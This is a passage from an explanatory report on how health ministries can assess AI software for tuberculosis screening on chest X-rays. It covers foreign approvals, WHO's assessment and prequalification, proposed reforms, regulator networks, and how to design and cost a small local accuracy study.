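2. Compare the maker, product name and version number on the certificate with those in the vendor's offer.
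3. Compare the approved use with the planned use.
4. Ask the vendor for its recalls and serious incidents in every country where it sells the product.
5. Decide what is still unknown, then refuse the product, require a local study or authorise it with conditions.

A ministry can base its version check on WHO's *Screening and triage of TB using computer aided detection software* (2024), a draft of the technical specification for prequalification. It requires proof of marketing authorisation for the same version that the vendor submits. The vendor must also supply a table of every version in its evidence, with the changes between them and the studies done on each. If a study used an earlier version, the vendor must explain why the changes don't affect the result. Any vendor that has applied to WHO should already have this table.

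Checking which use was approved can be just as informative. A chest X-ray product might have US clearance to move images with suspected collapsed lungs to the top of a radiologist's list, while its vendor sells it abroad to screen for tuberculosis in clinics that have no radiologist. The clearance would be genuine, but it would give the ministry almost no information about how well the product works in those clinics.

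Recalls are common enough to be worth asking about. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis that linked about 57 of 950 AI devices on the American market (6%) to a recall. Nearly half of the recalls came within a year of clearance.

### What carries over to another country

| What the ministry needs to know | What a foreign approval contributes | What the ministry still has to do |
|---|---|---|
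| Whether this is the product that the foreign authority assessed | A good answer, if the versions match | Read the version number on the clinic's computer |
| Whether the vendor controls quality | Good evidence, since the same company makes the software | Check that the certificate is current |
| What the product is for | A clear limit | Keep to it, or ask for new evidence |
| How accurate it is on local patients | Weak evidence | Find a study of similar patients, or run one |
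| Which threshold to use | Very little | Set one from local data and the supply of sputum tests |
| Whether patients benefit | Usually nothing | Compare care with and without the software |

An audit of quality management checks whether the maker records complaints, tests each release and controls changes to the code. The findings also apply in the importing country because these practices don't depend on where the buyer is. However, a local distributor may install the software, connect it to the X-ray machine and train the nurses, and the maker's certificate may not cover that work.

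A product's accuracy carries over to a new country only to the extent that the patients, equipment and definitions are similar. Approval can still filter out some products, because one that failed on the vendor's chosen patients would be less likely to be approved. But it can't show that a product that passed on those patients would also pass on people who have more old scars or are examined with an older machine.

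### Three devices out of 1,357

The method in Abulibdeh and colleagues' paper doesn't fully support its title, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, which is the usual evidence that foreign approval doesn't establish benefit.

The researchers listed every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. They used a program to search the FDA's public 510(k) summaries for links to ClinicalTrials.gov, the American trial registry, then checked the links by hand. This identified the 34 devices with a registered trial. The main measure was accuracy or another stand-in for health in 28 of the trials, something about workflow in three, and an outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life in three. The researchers also searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for device and company names together with words such as "mortality".

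This method misses trials for several reasons. Each summary dates from the time of clearance, so it can't link to a trial planned later, when hospitals are most likely to run large ones. Some summaries weren't available in full. The researchers did not search systematically for unregistered studies, and they would have found no link to a trial registered only in another country. They also counted only trials whose main measure was a patient outcome, which excluded any that recorded deaths only as a secondary result.

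Three is therefore a minimum. Even if the search missed nine of every ten outcome trials, the true number would be 30 devices, or 2.2%, and "very few" would still be fair. Radiology, the field most relevant to a buyer of X-ray software, had three registered trials for 1,059 devices, the lowest share of any field except anaesthesiology. Cardiology had 12 for 126.

The study behind this figure had no comparison group of ordinary devices, which may also have few outcome trials. Many AI devices only sharpen an image or measure an organ, and nobody would expect a mortality trial for each of them. A product used to decide who gets a tuberculosis test is different, because a wrong decision can leave someone untreated. A ministry should give US clearance no weight as proof of benefit and ask the vendor to name a trial.

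### A German predictor in South African hospitals

An importer can also run a trial before it applies. ITWeb's *Netcare submits AI clinical algorithm for approval* (2026) describes how Netcare, a South African private hospital group, tested software from the German company TCC Clinical Solutions in its own intensive care and high care units. The software uses heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen saturation and breathing rate to predict which patients are about to deteriorate. In August 2026, Netcare announced that it had applied to the South African regulator, SAHPRA, to become the local distributor.

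This is better evidence than a foreign certificate alone, since the patients, monitors and nurses were South African. The announcement describes the study as successful but gives no sensitivity, specificity or number of patients, so it is hard to judge how much better the evidence is. Netcare is the tester, applicant, future distributor and main customer, and researchers from both companies helped validate the software.

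Netcare wants to use the software across its hospitals, which raises the problem of prevalence again. Suppose the software catches 80% of patients who will deteriorate and raises no alarm for 90% of the others. If 20% of intensive care patients deteriorate, 1,000 patients produce 160 correct alarms and 80 false ones, so two in three alarms are correct. On an ordinary ward where 2% deteriorate, 1,000 patients produce 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so only about one in seven is correct. Nurses who get about six false alarms for every real one may stop responding to the alarms.

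More than half of American hospitals deployed a similar product, the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. An outside evaluation that Abulibdeh and colleagues cite found that the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

SAHPRA's decision may also not show that the predictor is accurate. The agency doesn't yet register individual devices, so if its approval was a distributor's licence, it would not mean that the agency had checked the predictor's accuracy. A public hospital that wanted to rely on Netcare's work should ask for the full results, broken down by type of ward. It should also ask whether the software gave earlier warning than the quick Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, a simple score that a nurse can work out by hand. If it didn't, the hospital would be paying for warnings it could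 already get from the score.

### WHO's assessment of tuberculosis software

WHO does something for tuberculosis software that neither American nor European approval does, which is to have competing products tested on the same images.

WHO's first recommendation of CAD, in 2021, covered the technology in general. According to its *Summary of the evidence and rationale*, the expert panel considered independent evaluations of the three products that had a CE mark by January 2020. The panel didn't know which brand was which, and WHO considered it essential that developers had no access to the test images. Many more brands and new versions of the original three then came onto the market, and a general recommendation was little help in choosing between them.

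In 2024 WHO invited manufacturers to submit their products. FIND, a non-profit organisation in Geneva that evaluates diagnostic tests, ran the software on its own platform. WHO's advisory group on tuberculosis diagnostics considered the results in January 2025, and in June WHO announced that six products had met its standards for people aged 15 and over. EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025) reprints the announcement. CAD4TB, qXR and Lunit's product are among the six, as is Genki, which Codlin and colleagues tested on photographs of film.

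*FIND Validation Platform chest radiography datasets for independent CAD evaluation in tuberculosis* (Arentz and Ruhwald, 2024) describes a collection of almost 20,000 X-rays from countries in five WHO regions. Nguyen and colleagues, one of whom works at WHO, add that the images come mainly from low- and middle-income countries and have laboratory results or expert readings attached. Few ministries could assemble a comparable collection. FIND doesn't share the images with developers and removes their access to the platform during tests, so they can't train their software on the test images or adjust it after seeing the results.

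The announcement leaves out how many products entered and what they had to achieve, both of which matter to a buyer. Passing was normal if eight products entered but a distinction if 30 did, although in that case a few borderline products may have passed by luck. A buyer can look for both details in WHO's policy statement, *Use of computer-aided detection software for tuberculosis screening* (2025), which has FIND's report as an annex, with separate chapters on screening in the community and in health facilities. A ministry should read the chapter that matches its own plans. The statement also carries WHO's standard disclaimer that naming a company's product does not mean WHO endorses it.

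The yardstick was evidently human performance, since WHO recommends CAD as a replacement for a human reader. Royal College of Radiologists of Thailand's *Performance of Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening in Chest X-Ray Images* (2025) shows how such a comparison works. The college tested CAD4TB version 7 for the health ministry on 1,012 Thai X-rays. Three radiologists read each image, and the majority opinion served as the reference standard. The researchers then set the software to match the radiologists on one measure and compared the other:

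| | Radiologists | CAD4TB |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity, with sensitivity at 90.2% | 94.1% | 94.4% |
| Sensitivity, with specificity at 94.1% | 90.2% | 90.4% |

The software did as well as the radiologists, even though the majority opinion included each radiologist's vote but not the software's. But the test had no sputum results, so it couldn't detect tuberculosis that both the radiologists and the software missed. The college also excluded people with HIV, and the radiologists judged that 58% of the images showed tuberculosis, a far higher share than in any screening programme.

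The Thai test also shows that a product-level pass does not establish which threshold to use. At the manufacturer's recommended threshold of 60, CAD4TB missed 91 of 585 cases. At 46, it missed 35 but raised 20 more false alarms. The college chose 46 using the same images it used to measure accuracy, and warns against using that threshold in clinics without further calibration. In the South African survey, the same version needed a far lower threshold of 3.

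WHO leaves the choice of threshold to countries. In *Beyond overall accuracy*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out that neither the 2021 recommendation nor the 2025 statement sets a universal one. WHO's recommendation is conditional, and they report that it rests on low-certainty evidence. According to Nguyen and colleagues, WHO advises programmes to run a short study on their own screening population to confirm that the chosen threshold finds enough cases and to see how many sputum tests it will require.

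A pass also does not mean that a product will reach a given accuracy in every clinic. In Worodria and colleagues' seven-country comparison, only three of the six products reached 70% specificity. The patients may have been harder to classify than FIND's, and matching a human reader is a different standard from reaching 70% specificity. A ministry can sensibly use WHO's list to narrow its choice to six products, but it still has to choose among them.

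### Prequalification and the 2026 pilot

WHO's policy assessment covers how well the software reads X-rays, and prequalification also covers the company and its documents. Mateen and colleagues recount that prequalification began in the 1980s as a guide for UNICEF's vaccine purchases, and that WHO extended it to medicines in 2001 and to diagnostic tests in 2010. WHO assesses a product's performance, its conformity with international quality standards and its suitability for poorer countries, then puts it on a public list. A product already approved by an authority WHO trusts can get a shorter review. Each country must still give its own authorisation, although WHO offers a joint procedure to speed this up.

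Until 2026 the only medical devices in this part of the programme were for male circumcision. WHO's *Prequalification of Medical Devices* announces a pilot that adds tuberculosis CAD, condoms and copper intrauterine devices. To be eligible, a CAD product must read digital X-rays in place of a human and have already passed the policy assessment. RADIFY is not among the six products that passed, so it can't apply yet. Eligibility doesn't guarantee that WHO will accept an application.

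The 2024 draft specification shows how much a vendor has to submit. The list includes:

- certificates for its quality system and approvals from regulators;
- its software design, known bugs and protection against hacking;
- its clinical evidence and tests with users;
- its sales, incidents and recalls worldwide;
- its instructions, labels and brochures.

The vendor must also describe the conditions in which the software will run, such as heat, unreliable power and poor internet connections. WHO checks compliance in later audits and removes products that fail.

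A ministry could overlook the draft's limits on use. The draft covers plain chest X-rays of people aged 15 or over, taken on a digital machine. It doesn't cover software that only assists a radiologist, and under it vendors should not rely on scanned film. A clinic that photographed its old films with a phone would be outside those limits even if the software performed well. The draft also doesn't cover the safety of any hardware supplied with the software.

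WHO prequalification does not assess clinical benefit. WHO leaves that to programme managers and health ministries, and says it needs separate studies. This division is reasonable in principle, since the benefit depends on local laboratories and treatment, but in practice it gives the hardest study to the organisations least able to run one. WHO does consider such studies when it writes its guidelines, so a ministry has some evidence to start from.

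In June 2026, WHO's page on the pilot listed the eligible types of device but no CAD product that had been through the process. A ministry that hears a product is prequalified should look for the exact version on WHO's public list, because being one of the six products in the policy statement doesn't mean it is prequalified.

Prequalification could soon matter a great deal for products bought with donor money. WHO's *Public announcement to TB in vitro diagnostics manufacturers* states that after 31 December 2026, certain tuberculosis laboratory tests that WHO had already endorsed will need both a WHO recommendation and prequalification before UN agencies can buy them. WHO's *Testing classes and products* also makes prequalification a condition of keeping a recommendation. WHO may set a similar rule for CAD once the pilot ends, but it has not announced one. The process can be slow. WHO published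 one of the specifications for the laboratory tests in the third quarter of 2022, then extended its deadline by a year, to the end of 2026, because it was still assessing several applications.

### The dispute over prequalifying AI

Mateen and colleagues take the case for prequalification seriously. Very few people anywhere know how to regulate medical AI, and poorer countries will need years to train their own regulators, so it makes sense for one expert team to serve every country. WHO has also shown it can move quickly in an emergency. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it listed 11 vaccines and 42 diagnostic tests and prequalified 17 medicines.

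Their main objection is that WHO developed the method for products that stay the same. A drug acts on human biology, which varies fairly little between countries, so a good trial in one place is a reasonable guide to another. An AI model's accuracy changes with the data it receives. They conclude that the clinical evidence WHO requires isn't "even a useful litmus test" and may give false assurance.

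The second half of that conclusion is stronger than the first. A test that removed the worst of the 12 products in the South African comparison would help any buyer, even if it couldn't predict how accurate the best ones would be in a particular clinic. The danger is that a ministry might treat a pass as a guarantee and skip the local study.

Updates cause a different problem. Some regulators, including the FDA, can agree in advance on changes that a vendor may make without a new application. Suppose WHO lists version 7.1 and the FDA's agreement lets the vendor move to 7.2. The ministry must then choose between a listed version that the vendor may stop supporting and a current one that WHO hasn't assessed. Mateen and colleagues worry that national regulators might avoid flexible rules on updates to stay in line with the list. WHO could reduce this conflict by reviewing updates quickly, but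 the delays with laboratory tests suggest it may struggle to do so.

They also think WHO's method for deciding how many cases a validation study needs is outdated, because it borrows from drug research and doesn't use recent work on testing prediction models, but they call this easy to fix. They also ask what prequalification adds for tuberculosis CAD when strict regulators have already approved many products. One answer is that those regulators weren't assessing the software for clinics in Malawi or Nepal. WHO's requirements on power, climate and connectivity address that gap.

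The paper proposes two reform packages. In the more modest one, WHO would keep checking vendors against international standards for quality management, medical software and AI management. Vendors could approach WHO with a product instead of waiting for WHO to invite applications for that type, as makers of mosquito-control products already can. A country could rely on WHO's assessment only if its own regulator met a set standard, including the ability to monitor AI in use.

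Under the more radical package, regional and national regulators would take over this kind of checking, and WHO would move to generative AI, which produces text or images. A company would give WHO a confidential file that it would probably not show to 50 separate regulators, with details of its model that include the architecture and training data. WHO would audit the file and might test the model for weaknesses. Once one or more countries had also validated the model locally, WHO would issue a digital certificate tied to that exact version. Other countries could confirm that they had the certified version and run only a bridging study, a smaller test of whether the results hold for their own patients.

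| Arrangement | What a weak regulator would have to do |
|---|---|
| Prequalification as it stands | Authorise the product, and ideally check it locally |
| Modest reform | Show that it can monitor AI in use before it may rely on WHO |
| Radical reform | Run a bridging study, and depend on regional bodies for ordinary AI devices |

The modest reform would give governments a reason to build monitoring systems, but it could also exclude the countries that need help most. Many African countries don't regularly monitor products after sale. If they could not rely on WHO's assessment, they might have no assessment at all, or receive products through donors without the regulator's review. A gentler version would grant a temporary licence for a few clinics, on condition that someone reports the results.

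The radical reform requires a bridging study from countries that may have no laboratory to run one. Updates also remain a problem. One option in the proposal is to tie the certificate to a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the software's files that changes whenever the files do. Every update would then need a new certificate. A clinic using a model over the internet couldn't compute the hash itself, so it would have to trust the vendor about which version was running.

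The paper argues that money for a large WHO programme might be better spent on regional bodies such as the African Medicines Agency. Darko, its third author, now runs that agency, so she has relevant experience but also an interest in the outcome.

### Regulators that share the work

The African Medicines Agency, an African Union body in Kigali, is responsible for harmonising how countries regulate medical products. Darko writes in The New Times' *Building Africa's Pharmaceutical Future Starts With Regulation* (2026) that the agency connects and strengthens national regulators without replacing them. It wants to set up a hub where manufacturers can get early, non-binding advice. The article mentions makers of medical devices but not AI. For now, a ministry shouldn't expect the agency to assess an X-ray product for it.

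HealthAI, a non-profit organisation in Geneva, runs a network specifically for AI in health, the Global Regulatory Network. HealthAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) names seven countries that joined that year: the United Kingdom, Singapore, Vietnam, India, Brazil, Indonesia and Zambia. Peru, Rwanda and the Philippines had agreed to join in early 2026. Members can get technical help and contribute to a public directory of AI products and to an early warning system for harm.

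Such a warning system could be very useful to small countries. Suppose ten of them use the same product, and each independently has a 10% chance per year of noticing a particular fault. A country on its own will probably go years without finding it. If the ten share what they find, there is a 65% chance that at least one will notice the fault within a year and alert the others.

The network is not yet fully operating. Its only clear activities in 2025 were meetings, training and advice, including work with officials in Lusaka. In its own annual report, HealthAI promises that new governance tools will "go live" the following year. A ministry should treat the directory and the warning system as plans until HealthAI can show it an entry for a product or an alert about one.

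Countries joined through different kinds of bodies. Britain's member is its device regulator, and the head of Singapore's regulator signed for that country. But Vietnam's agreement is with a health information centre, India's is with a research institute and a government AI programme, and the director of a data and technology centre signed for Indonesia. These bodies may know a lot about AI, but a warning protects patients only if it reaches someone with the power to stop a product's use.

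Neighbouring countries could more simply divide the work among themselves without waiting for either organisation. One could check the vendor's certificates and version history, another could test the software on X-rays from several of the countries with diagnoses confirmed by sputum tests, and all could share the results. Each country would still have to set its own threshold for flagging people and decide whether it has enough sputum tests and treatment for those flagged.

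## Running a small local accuracy study

A ministry with no evaluators of its own can still measure a product's accuracy on local patients if a university and a reference laboratory do most of the work. The study needs an X-ray, a software score and a sputum result for each patient. The hard parts are finding enough people with tuberculosis, testing people whom the software didn't flag, and keeping the vendor away from the data.

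WHO's *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* (April 2021) contains a protocol that a programme can adapt for its ethics committee, and comes with an online tool that does the calculations. WHO wrote the document with TDR, a research programme on tropical diseases. The protocol is for programmes that have already decided to use CAD and only need a threshold, so a ministry that hasn't bought a product yet has to add a rule for rejecting it.

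### The protocol

1. Write down the question: the product and version, the X-ray machines, the kind of patient, and what will happen to people who score above the threshold. Several clinics can share a study if they see similar patients. A city hospital, a screening programme for miners and a rural campaign each need their own.
2. Enrol every eligible patient in the order they arrive. Nurses who choose for themselves may pick people who look ill, and these are the easiest cases for the software.
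3. Take sputum from everyone, including people with clear X-rays, and don't tell the laboratory what the software scored.
4. Run the software on a computer that the vendor can't reach.
5. Choose the threshold on one group of patients and confirm it on another.
6. Apply a decision rule that the ministry wrote and dated before anyone saw the results.

WHO's version of the study excludes children under 15, pregnant women and people who don't consent. The study should keep patients with poor X-rays. RCRT, the Thai college of radiologists, left out images with bad positioning, exposure or movement when it tested CAD4TB. A clinic can't leave out those patients, so a local study should report how many images the software rejected and how many of the patients in them had tuberculosis.

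The choice of sputum test also affects the result. WHO's toolkit recommends a rapid molecular test such as Xpert as the reference standard, with culture as an alternative. Xpert is quicker than culture but misses some cases. *Analysis of tuberculosis prevalence surveys in Africa* reports that in Lesotho's survey, 36% of people with tuberculosis confirmed by culture had a negative Xpert result.

Suppose 100 people have culture-confirmed tuberculosis and Xpert detects 64 of them. The software flags 60 of those 64, but only 24 of the other 36, who tend to have fewer bacteria and milder disease. Its sensitivity is 84% against culture and 94% against Xpert. Using both tests is better if the laboratory can do so. In the South African study by Qin and colleagues, culture was positive in 189 of the 258 people with tuberculosis and Xpert in 197, so either test alone would have missed about a quarter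 of them.

### How many patients

Among n people with tuberculosis, the share that the software flags varies by chance around its true sensitivity, p. The standard deviation of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n), and about 95% of studies get a result within 1.96 standard deviations of the truth. If the ministry wants to be within a distance d, it sets 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) equal to d and solves for n:

n = z²p(1 − p)/d², where z = 1.96

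For an expected sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, the study needs 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05², or about 138, people with tuberculosis. If 2% of patients have the disease, the study has to enrol about 138 / 0.02 = 6,900 patients to find them.

| Margin around 90% sensitivity | Cases needed | Patients at 2% prevalence | Patients at 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 138 | 6,900 | 1,380 |
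| 7 points | 71 | 3,550 | 710 |
| 10 points | 35 | 1,750 | 350 |

About half of studies that enrol 6,900 people will find fewer than 138 cases, so it's safer to keep enrolling until the laboratory has confirmed 138. At 0.5% prevalence the study would need 27,600 people, and WHO says the design may not suit places where prevalence is below about 1%. A study in clinics, among people who already have symptoms, is much cheaper than one in the community, but its result applies only to clinics.

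The formula also requires a guess at the sensitivity before the study begins. If the true sensitivity is 64%, as it was for CAD4TB in South Africa at a threshold taken from another study, 138 cases give a margin of error of 8 percentage points instead of 5. That would still be precise enough to show that the tool was performing badly.

A study needs more people if it is also meant to measure accuracy within a subgroup. A quarter of the South African cases were in people with HIV. At that share, 138 cases would include about 35 people with HIV, and the margin of error for them would be 10 percentage points. A ministry that wants a separate threshold for people with HIV would need to recruit extra patients from that group.

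### Why WHO asks vendors for more

The draft specification for prequalification from WHO (2024) recommends much larger studies:

| | WHO's toolkit for programmes | WHO's draft for vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How sensitive is the software here? | Is the software less than 10 points worse than human readers? |
| Cases, if sampled separately | 138 | 760 |
| People without tuberculosis, if sampled separately | 138 | More than 1,500 |
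| Clinic patients at 10% prevalence | 1,380 | More than 3,100 |
| People screened at 2% prevalence | 6,900 | More than 15,350 |

The vendor has to compare the software with radiologists on the same X-rays and show that it is less than 10 points worse. The draft also requires the study to have a 90% chance of showing this if it is true. Suppose radiologists find 90% of cases and the software is really 5 points worse. The study then needs 758 cases to distinguish a gap of 5 points from a gap of 10. If the software is only 1 point worse, 257 cases are enough, because a gap of 1 point is easier to distinguish from a gap of 10. Halving the distance between the two gaps roughly quadruples the number of cases needed.

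The recommendations don't all use the same assumption. The 760 cases allow for a 5-point loss, while the 15,350 people allow for only a 1-point loss. With a 5-point loss, the draft's own calculations call for 41,900 people. A vendor that screened 15,350 people with software 5 points worse than radiologists would therefore have well under a 90% chance of passing. (At 2% prevalence, 15,350 people include about 307 cases rather than 257, because the calculation allows for uncertainty about prevalence.)

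Anyone designing a study for prequalification should take the numbers from the final 2025 text. A ministry doesn't need to match those numbers, because it is asking a narrower question about one product and one kind of patient. It also doesn't have to pay three radiologists to read every image.

### Choosing the threshold and the rule

To use WHO's online tool, the researchers upload a spreadsheet with a patient number, a score from 0 to 100 and a sputum result for each person, and enter the prevalence, the size of the population and the price of a test. The tool then lists sensitivity, specificity, missed cases and testing costs at every threshold.

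It would be a mistake to pick the best-looking threshold in that list and report its sensitivity as the result. Suppose a study finds 69 people with tuberculosis, and the researchers set the threshold so that the software flags 62 of them. The measured sensitivity is 90% because they chose the threshold to make it 90%. In future patients, the sensitivity at that threshold could plausibly be between 80% and 95%.

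The simplest protection is to split the study by date. Researchers choose the threshold using patients from the first few months, the ministry signs and dates it, and the researchers then test it on later patients. This takes more cases, because 69 to choose the threshold and 138 to confirm it add up to 207, which means enrolling 10,350 people at 2% prevalence. A cheaper option is to choose the threshold on stored X-rays of local patients with confirmed tuberculosis and use all the new patients to confirm it. If the stored cases were more advanced than the new ones, the threshold will be too high, and testing it on the new patients will show this.

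The decision rule should cover both missed cases and workload. With 138 cases in the confirmation group, a ministry might accept the product if it flags at least 120 of them and no more than 300 of every 1,000 patients, assuming the laboratory can handle that many. Flagging 120 of 138 cases is a sensitivity of 87%, with the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval just above 80%. A product with a true sensitivity of 90% would meet the sensitivity requirement about nine times in ten, and one with a true sensitivity of 80% would meet it about one time in 40.

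The ministry should also write down what will happen if the product fails. Lowering the threshold afterwards may be sensible, but the new threshold needs to be tested on new patients. Otherwise, a vendor or an eager donor can always find a threshold at which the product would have passed.

### The cases below the threshold

Testing everyone's sputum is expensive, and most of the money goes on people whom the software didn't flag, very few of whom have tuberculosis. It is tempting to test only a sample of them. Suppose that a programme screens 5,000 people and tests everyone who was flagged, but only a random one in ten of the rest:

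| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 1,500 | 3,500 |
| People tested | 1,500 | 350 |
| Cases found | 90 | 1 |
| Cases estimated | 90 | 10 |

Each tested person in the right-hand column stands for ten people, so the one case there represents about ten. The estimated sensitivity is 90 / (90 + 10), or 90%. If the researchers forget the sampling and count only the cases they found, they get 90 / 91, or 99%. The same mistake makes specificity look too low. The software cleared 349 of the 1,759 tested people without tuberculosis, or 20%, while the correct estimate is about 71%.

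The 90% is the right estimate, but it is very uncertain. One case in 350 people is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.007% to 1.6%, or from less than one missed case to about 55 among 3,500 people. The sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from 62% (90 / 145) to nearly 100%.

A single patient can change the estimate substantially. It would have been 100% with no cases among the 350, and 82% with two. Even if the software had missed exactly ten people, about 35% of studies that tested a random tenth of the unflagged group would find none of them and give an estimate of 100%.

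Testing more of the unflagged people narrows the range for sensitivity, but slowly. If the researchers tested half of them and found five cases, the sensitivity would be between roughly 79% and 97%. If they tested all 3,500 and found ten, it would be between about 82% and 95%. Testing everyone instead of one in ten takes 3,150 more tests, which would cost about $41,000 at the $13 per test that WHO's toolkit assumes.

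Statisticians call the underlying problem verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives an invented example from cancer screening. Of 100 people with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of these have cancer. Of 400 people with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and five of these have cancer. Counting only the people biopsied gives a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 58%. Scaling the biopsy results up to each group's full size gives a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 91%, so the scan misses more than four in ten cancers. As the title indicates, such corrections work poorly when a study finds few missed cases, as is usual in tuberculosis screening.

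The scaling method comes from the statisticians Begg and Greenes. *Evaluating predictive screening for children's post-injury mental health* used it after following up all 85 children who screened as at risk on a questionnaire, but only 92 of the 205 who screened as low-risk. The method requires the missing-at-random assumption (Arifin and Yusof, 2022, *Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling*). Here, this means that among people with the same software result, whether someone got a sputum test had nothing to do with whether they were sick.

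Choosing the unflagged people to test from a random list makes them representative of all unflagged people at the start. If nurses instead choose those who are coughing, the tested group will contain too many tuberculosis cases and the software will look worse than it is. Missing samples can also bias the results, since people with early disease often can't produce sputum. The study should report how many samples were missing among flagged and unflagged people, and recalculate the sensitivity on the assumption that people without samples had tuberculosis more often than the rest.

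Another approach is to model the missing results. *Accuracy of computer-aided chest X-ray in community-based tuberculosis screening* used data from Kenya's national survey, in which only about 8,000 of 62,000 people had a sputum test. The study included everyone's data by using a latent class model, which treats each person's true condition as unknown and infers it from several imperfect results. Such a model works best if the tests make their mistakes independently, but a radiologist and a CAD product look at the same X-ray and can both miss the same faint shadow. A ministry shouldn't rely on this kind of model without a statistician, and even then it should test some unflagged people.

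### Saving on sputum tests

Readers can use the toolkit's figures to compare budgets. In WHO's example, two sites each do ten tests a day for 20 days a month, or 400 tests a month in total.

| Design | Tests | Cost at $13 each | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community, 2% prevalence, everyone tested | 6,900 | $89,700 | 17 months |
| Clinics, 10% prevalence, everyone tested | 1,380 | $17,940 | 3 to 4 months |
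| 5,000 screened, one in ten unflagged people tested | 1,850 | $24,050 | 5 months |
| 138 stored cases, plus new clinic patients without tuberculosis | About 360 | $4,680 | 1 month |

These costs don't include staff, transport, cultures or X-rays. WHO suggests about $1,000 for the ethics application, and the study also needs a manager.

Stored survey images offer the best value because the sputum tests are already paid for. Vanobberghen, Keter and Jacobs (2024) argue in *Computer-aided detection thresholds for digital chest radiography interpretation in tuberculosis diagnostic algorithms* that national surveys can help programmes set thresholds for screening the general population. *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes* reused images from Lesotho's survey and from 1,220 people in an earlier study of patients with symptoms.

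A survey is a fair test only if its patients and machines still resemble those in the clinics and the vendor never had the images. The survey team may also have skipped sputum tests for people with clear X-rays, which leaves the problem of missed cases. Old records can also be incomplete. The South African researchers had to exclude 2,456 people whose data were inaccessible or had no patient identification.

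The cheapest design in the table is an enriched sample, in which researchers select people with and without tuberculosis separately. They can find the cases in a tuberculosis clinic's files instead of screening thousands of people. WHO's toolkit gives 138 as the matching number of people without the disease, but this assumes that specificity is also about 90%. If specificity is 70%, estimating it to within 5 percentage points takes 323 people without the disease. At 10% prevalence, researchers have to test about 360 new clinic patients to find 323 who don't have tuberculosis.

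Enrichment works only if the selected cases resemble those the programme will encounter. Clinic patients tend to be sicker than people found by a screening van, so WHO says clinic records can't be used to calibrate software for community screening, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that enriched data may overstate accuracy. The researchers also need an outside estimate of prevalence to predict the number of false alarms.

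Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that uses a model's predictions for patients who had no sputum test. Suppose that a clinic has X-rays of 5,000 people and tests a random 500, ten of whom (2.0%) have tuberculosis. A second AI product calls 5% of the tested people suspicious, but 6% of all 5,000. The tested group evidently had slightly too few suspicious X-rays, so the method raises the 2.0% a little:

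estimate = share sick among the tested + w × (share suspicious among everyone − share suspicious among the tested)

The weight w depends on how closely the predictions match the sputum results. If eight of the 25 people judged suspicious in the tested group had tuberculosis, the best w is about 0.3 and the estimate becomes 2.3%. The same calculation can estimate the number of cases among unflagged people, which is needed to measure sensitivity.

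The people tested must be a random sample of everyone, but the method is valid even if the predictions are poor. Poor predictions just don't reduce the number of tests needed by much. The largest possible reduction is roughly the square of the correlation between the predictions and the truth. For a product with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, at 2% prevalence, this is about 3%, which isn't worth the trouble. At 40% prevalence, with 95% sensitivity and specificity, it would be about 80%. The method is therefore much more promising for something like prostate biopsies than for tuberculosis screening.

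A ministry that expects to buy CAD in a year or two can start its study now. WHO suggests collecting X-rays and sputum results from every new patient until there are enough cases, then running the software on the X-rays once it is available. The ministry can use the same collection to compare several products before it signs a contract.

### Keeping the test images secret

Like FIND, Qin and colleagues withheld the test images from the vendors. They stored the X-rays on a server belonging to the Stop TB Partnership, an international organisation in Geneva, installed each product there, and exported the scores. When a product needed more computing power, they did the same on a Google cloud server. The only images the vendors received were four files for checking that the software would run, and the researchers left these out of the study.

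A ministry can do much the same with one computer at a university. The vendor's technician installs the software, tries it on a few practice images and leaves. The university records the version number, disconnects the computer from the internet, runs the study images and copies out the scores. If the software works only over the internet, the vendor can see every image, even if the contract requires it to delete them. The ministry should assume it can't reuse those images to test that vendor's next version.

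Secrecy also matters after the study. The South African team will share anonymised patient data on request but not the X-rays, which it is reserving for future evaluations. India is more open with MIDAS, a programme to build medical image collections. According to *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* (2026), its first collection, 1,000 images of mouth lesions from six cancer centres, is free for non-commercial use, and users downloaded it 738 times within a month of its listing on the national AI platform. Publishing the images helps developers build products for Indian patients, but a ministry can no longer be sure that a given model hasn't trained on them. A country could publish part of its collection and keep the rest secret for testing.

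Even a secret test set becomes less reliable if vendors can retake the test repeatedly. Suppose that 20 products all have a true sensitivity of 85% and make their mistakes independently. On a test with 138 cases, the best will typically score about 90% by luck. A vendor that submitted many versions and got an exact score each time could exploit this without ever seeing an image. The university should limit the number of attempts and tell vendors only whether they passed.

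### Permission to use the records

Patient records are usually the hardest thing to get, and the permissions can take longer than the study. In South Africa, the national health department approved the request, and ethics committees in South Africa and Germany approved the research. The South African Medical Research Council automatically removed the identifying details before anyone else handled the images. Removing these details takes care, because a standard X-ray file can store them alongside the picture, and some machines print them on the picture.

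Keeping the images in the country makes approval simpler. The CAD4TB study that reused images from South Africa and Lesotho sent them to Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands, where a researcher ran the software offline. This avoided exposing the data to the internet, but patients' X-rays still went to another continent. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* points out that few data protection laws in low- and middle-income countries, including India's 2023 act, deal explicitly with sending clinical research data abroad. Where the law doesn't cover such transfers, officials may refuse or delay a request because nobody is sure who can approve it.

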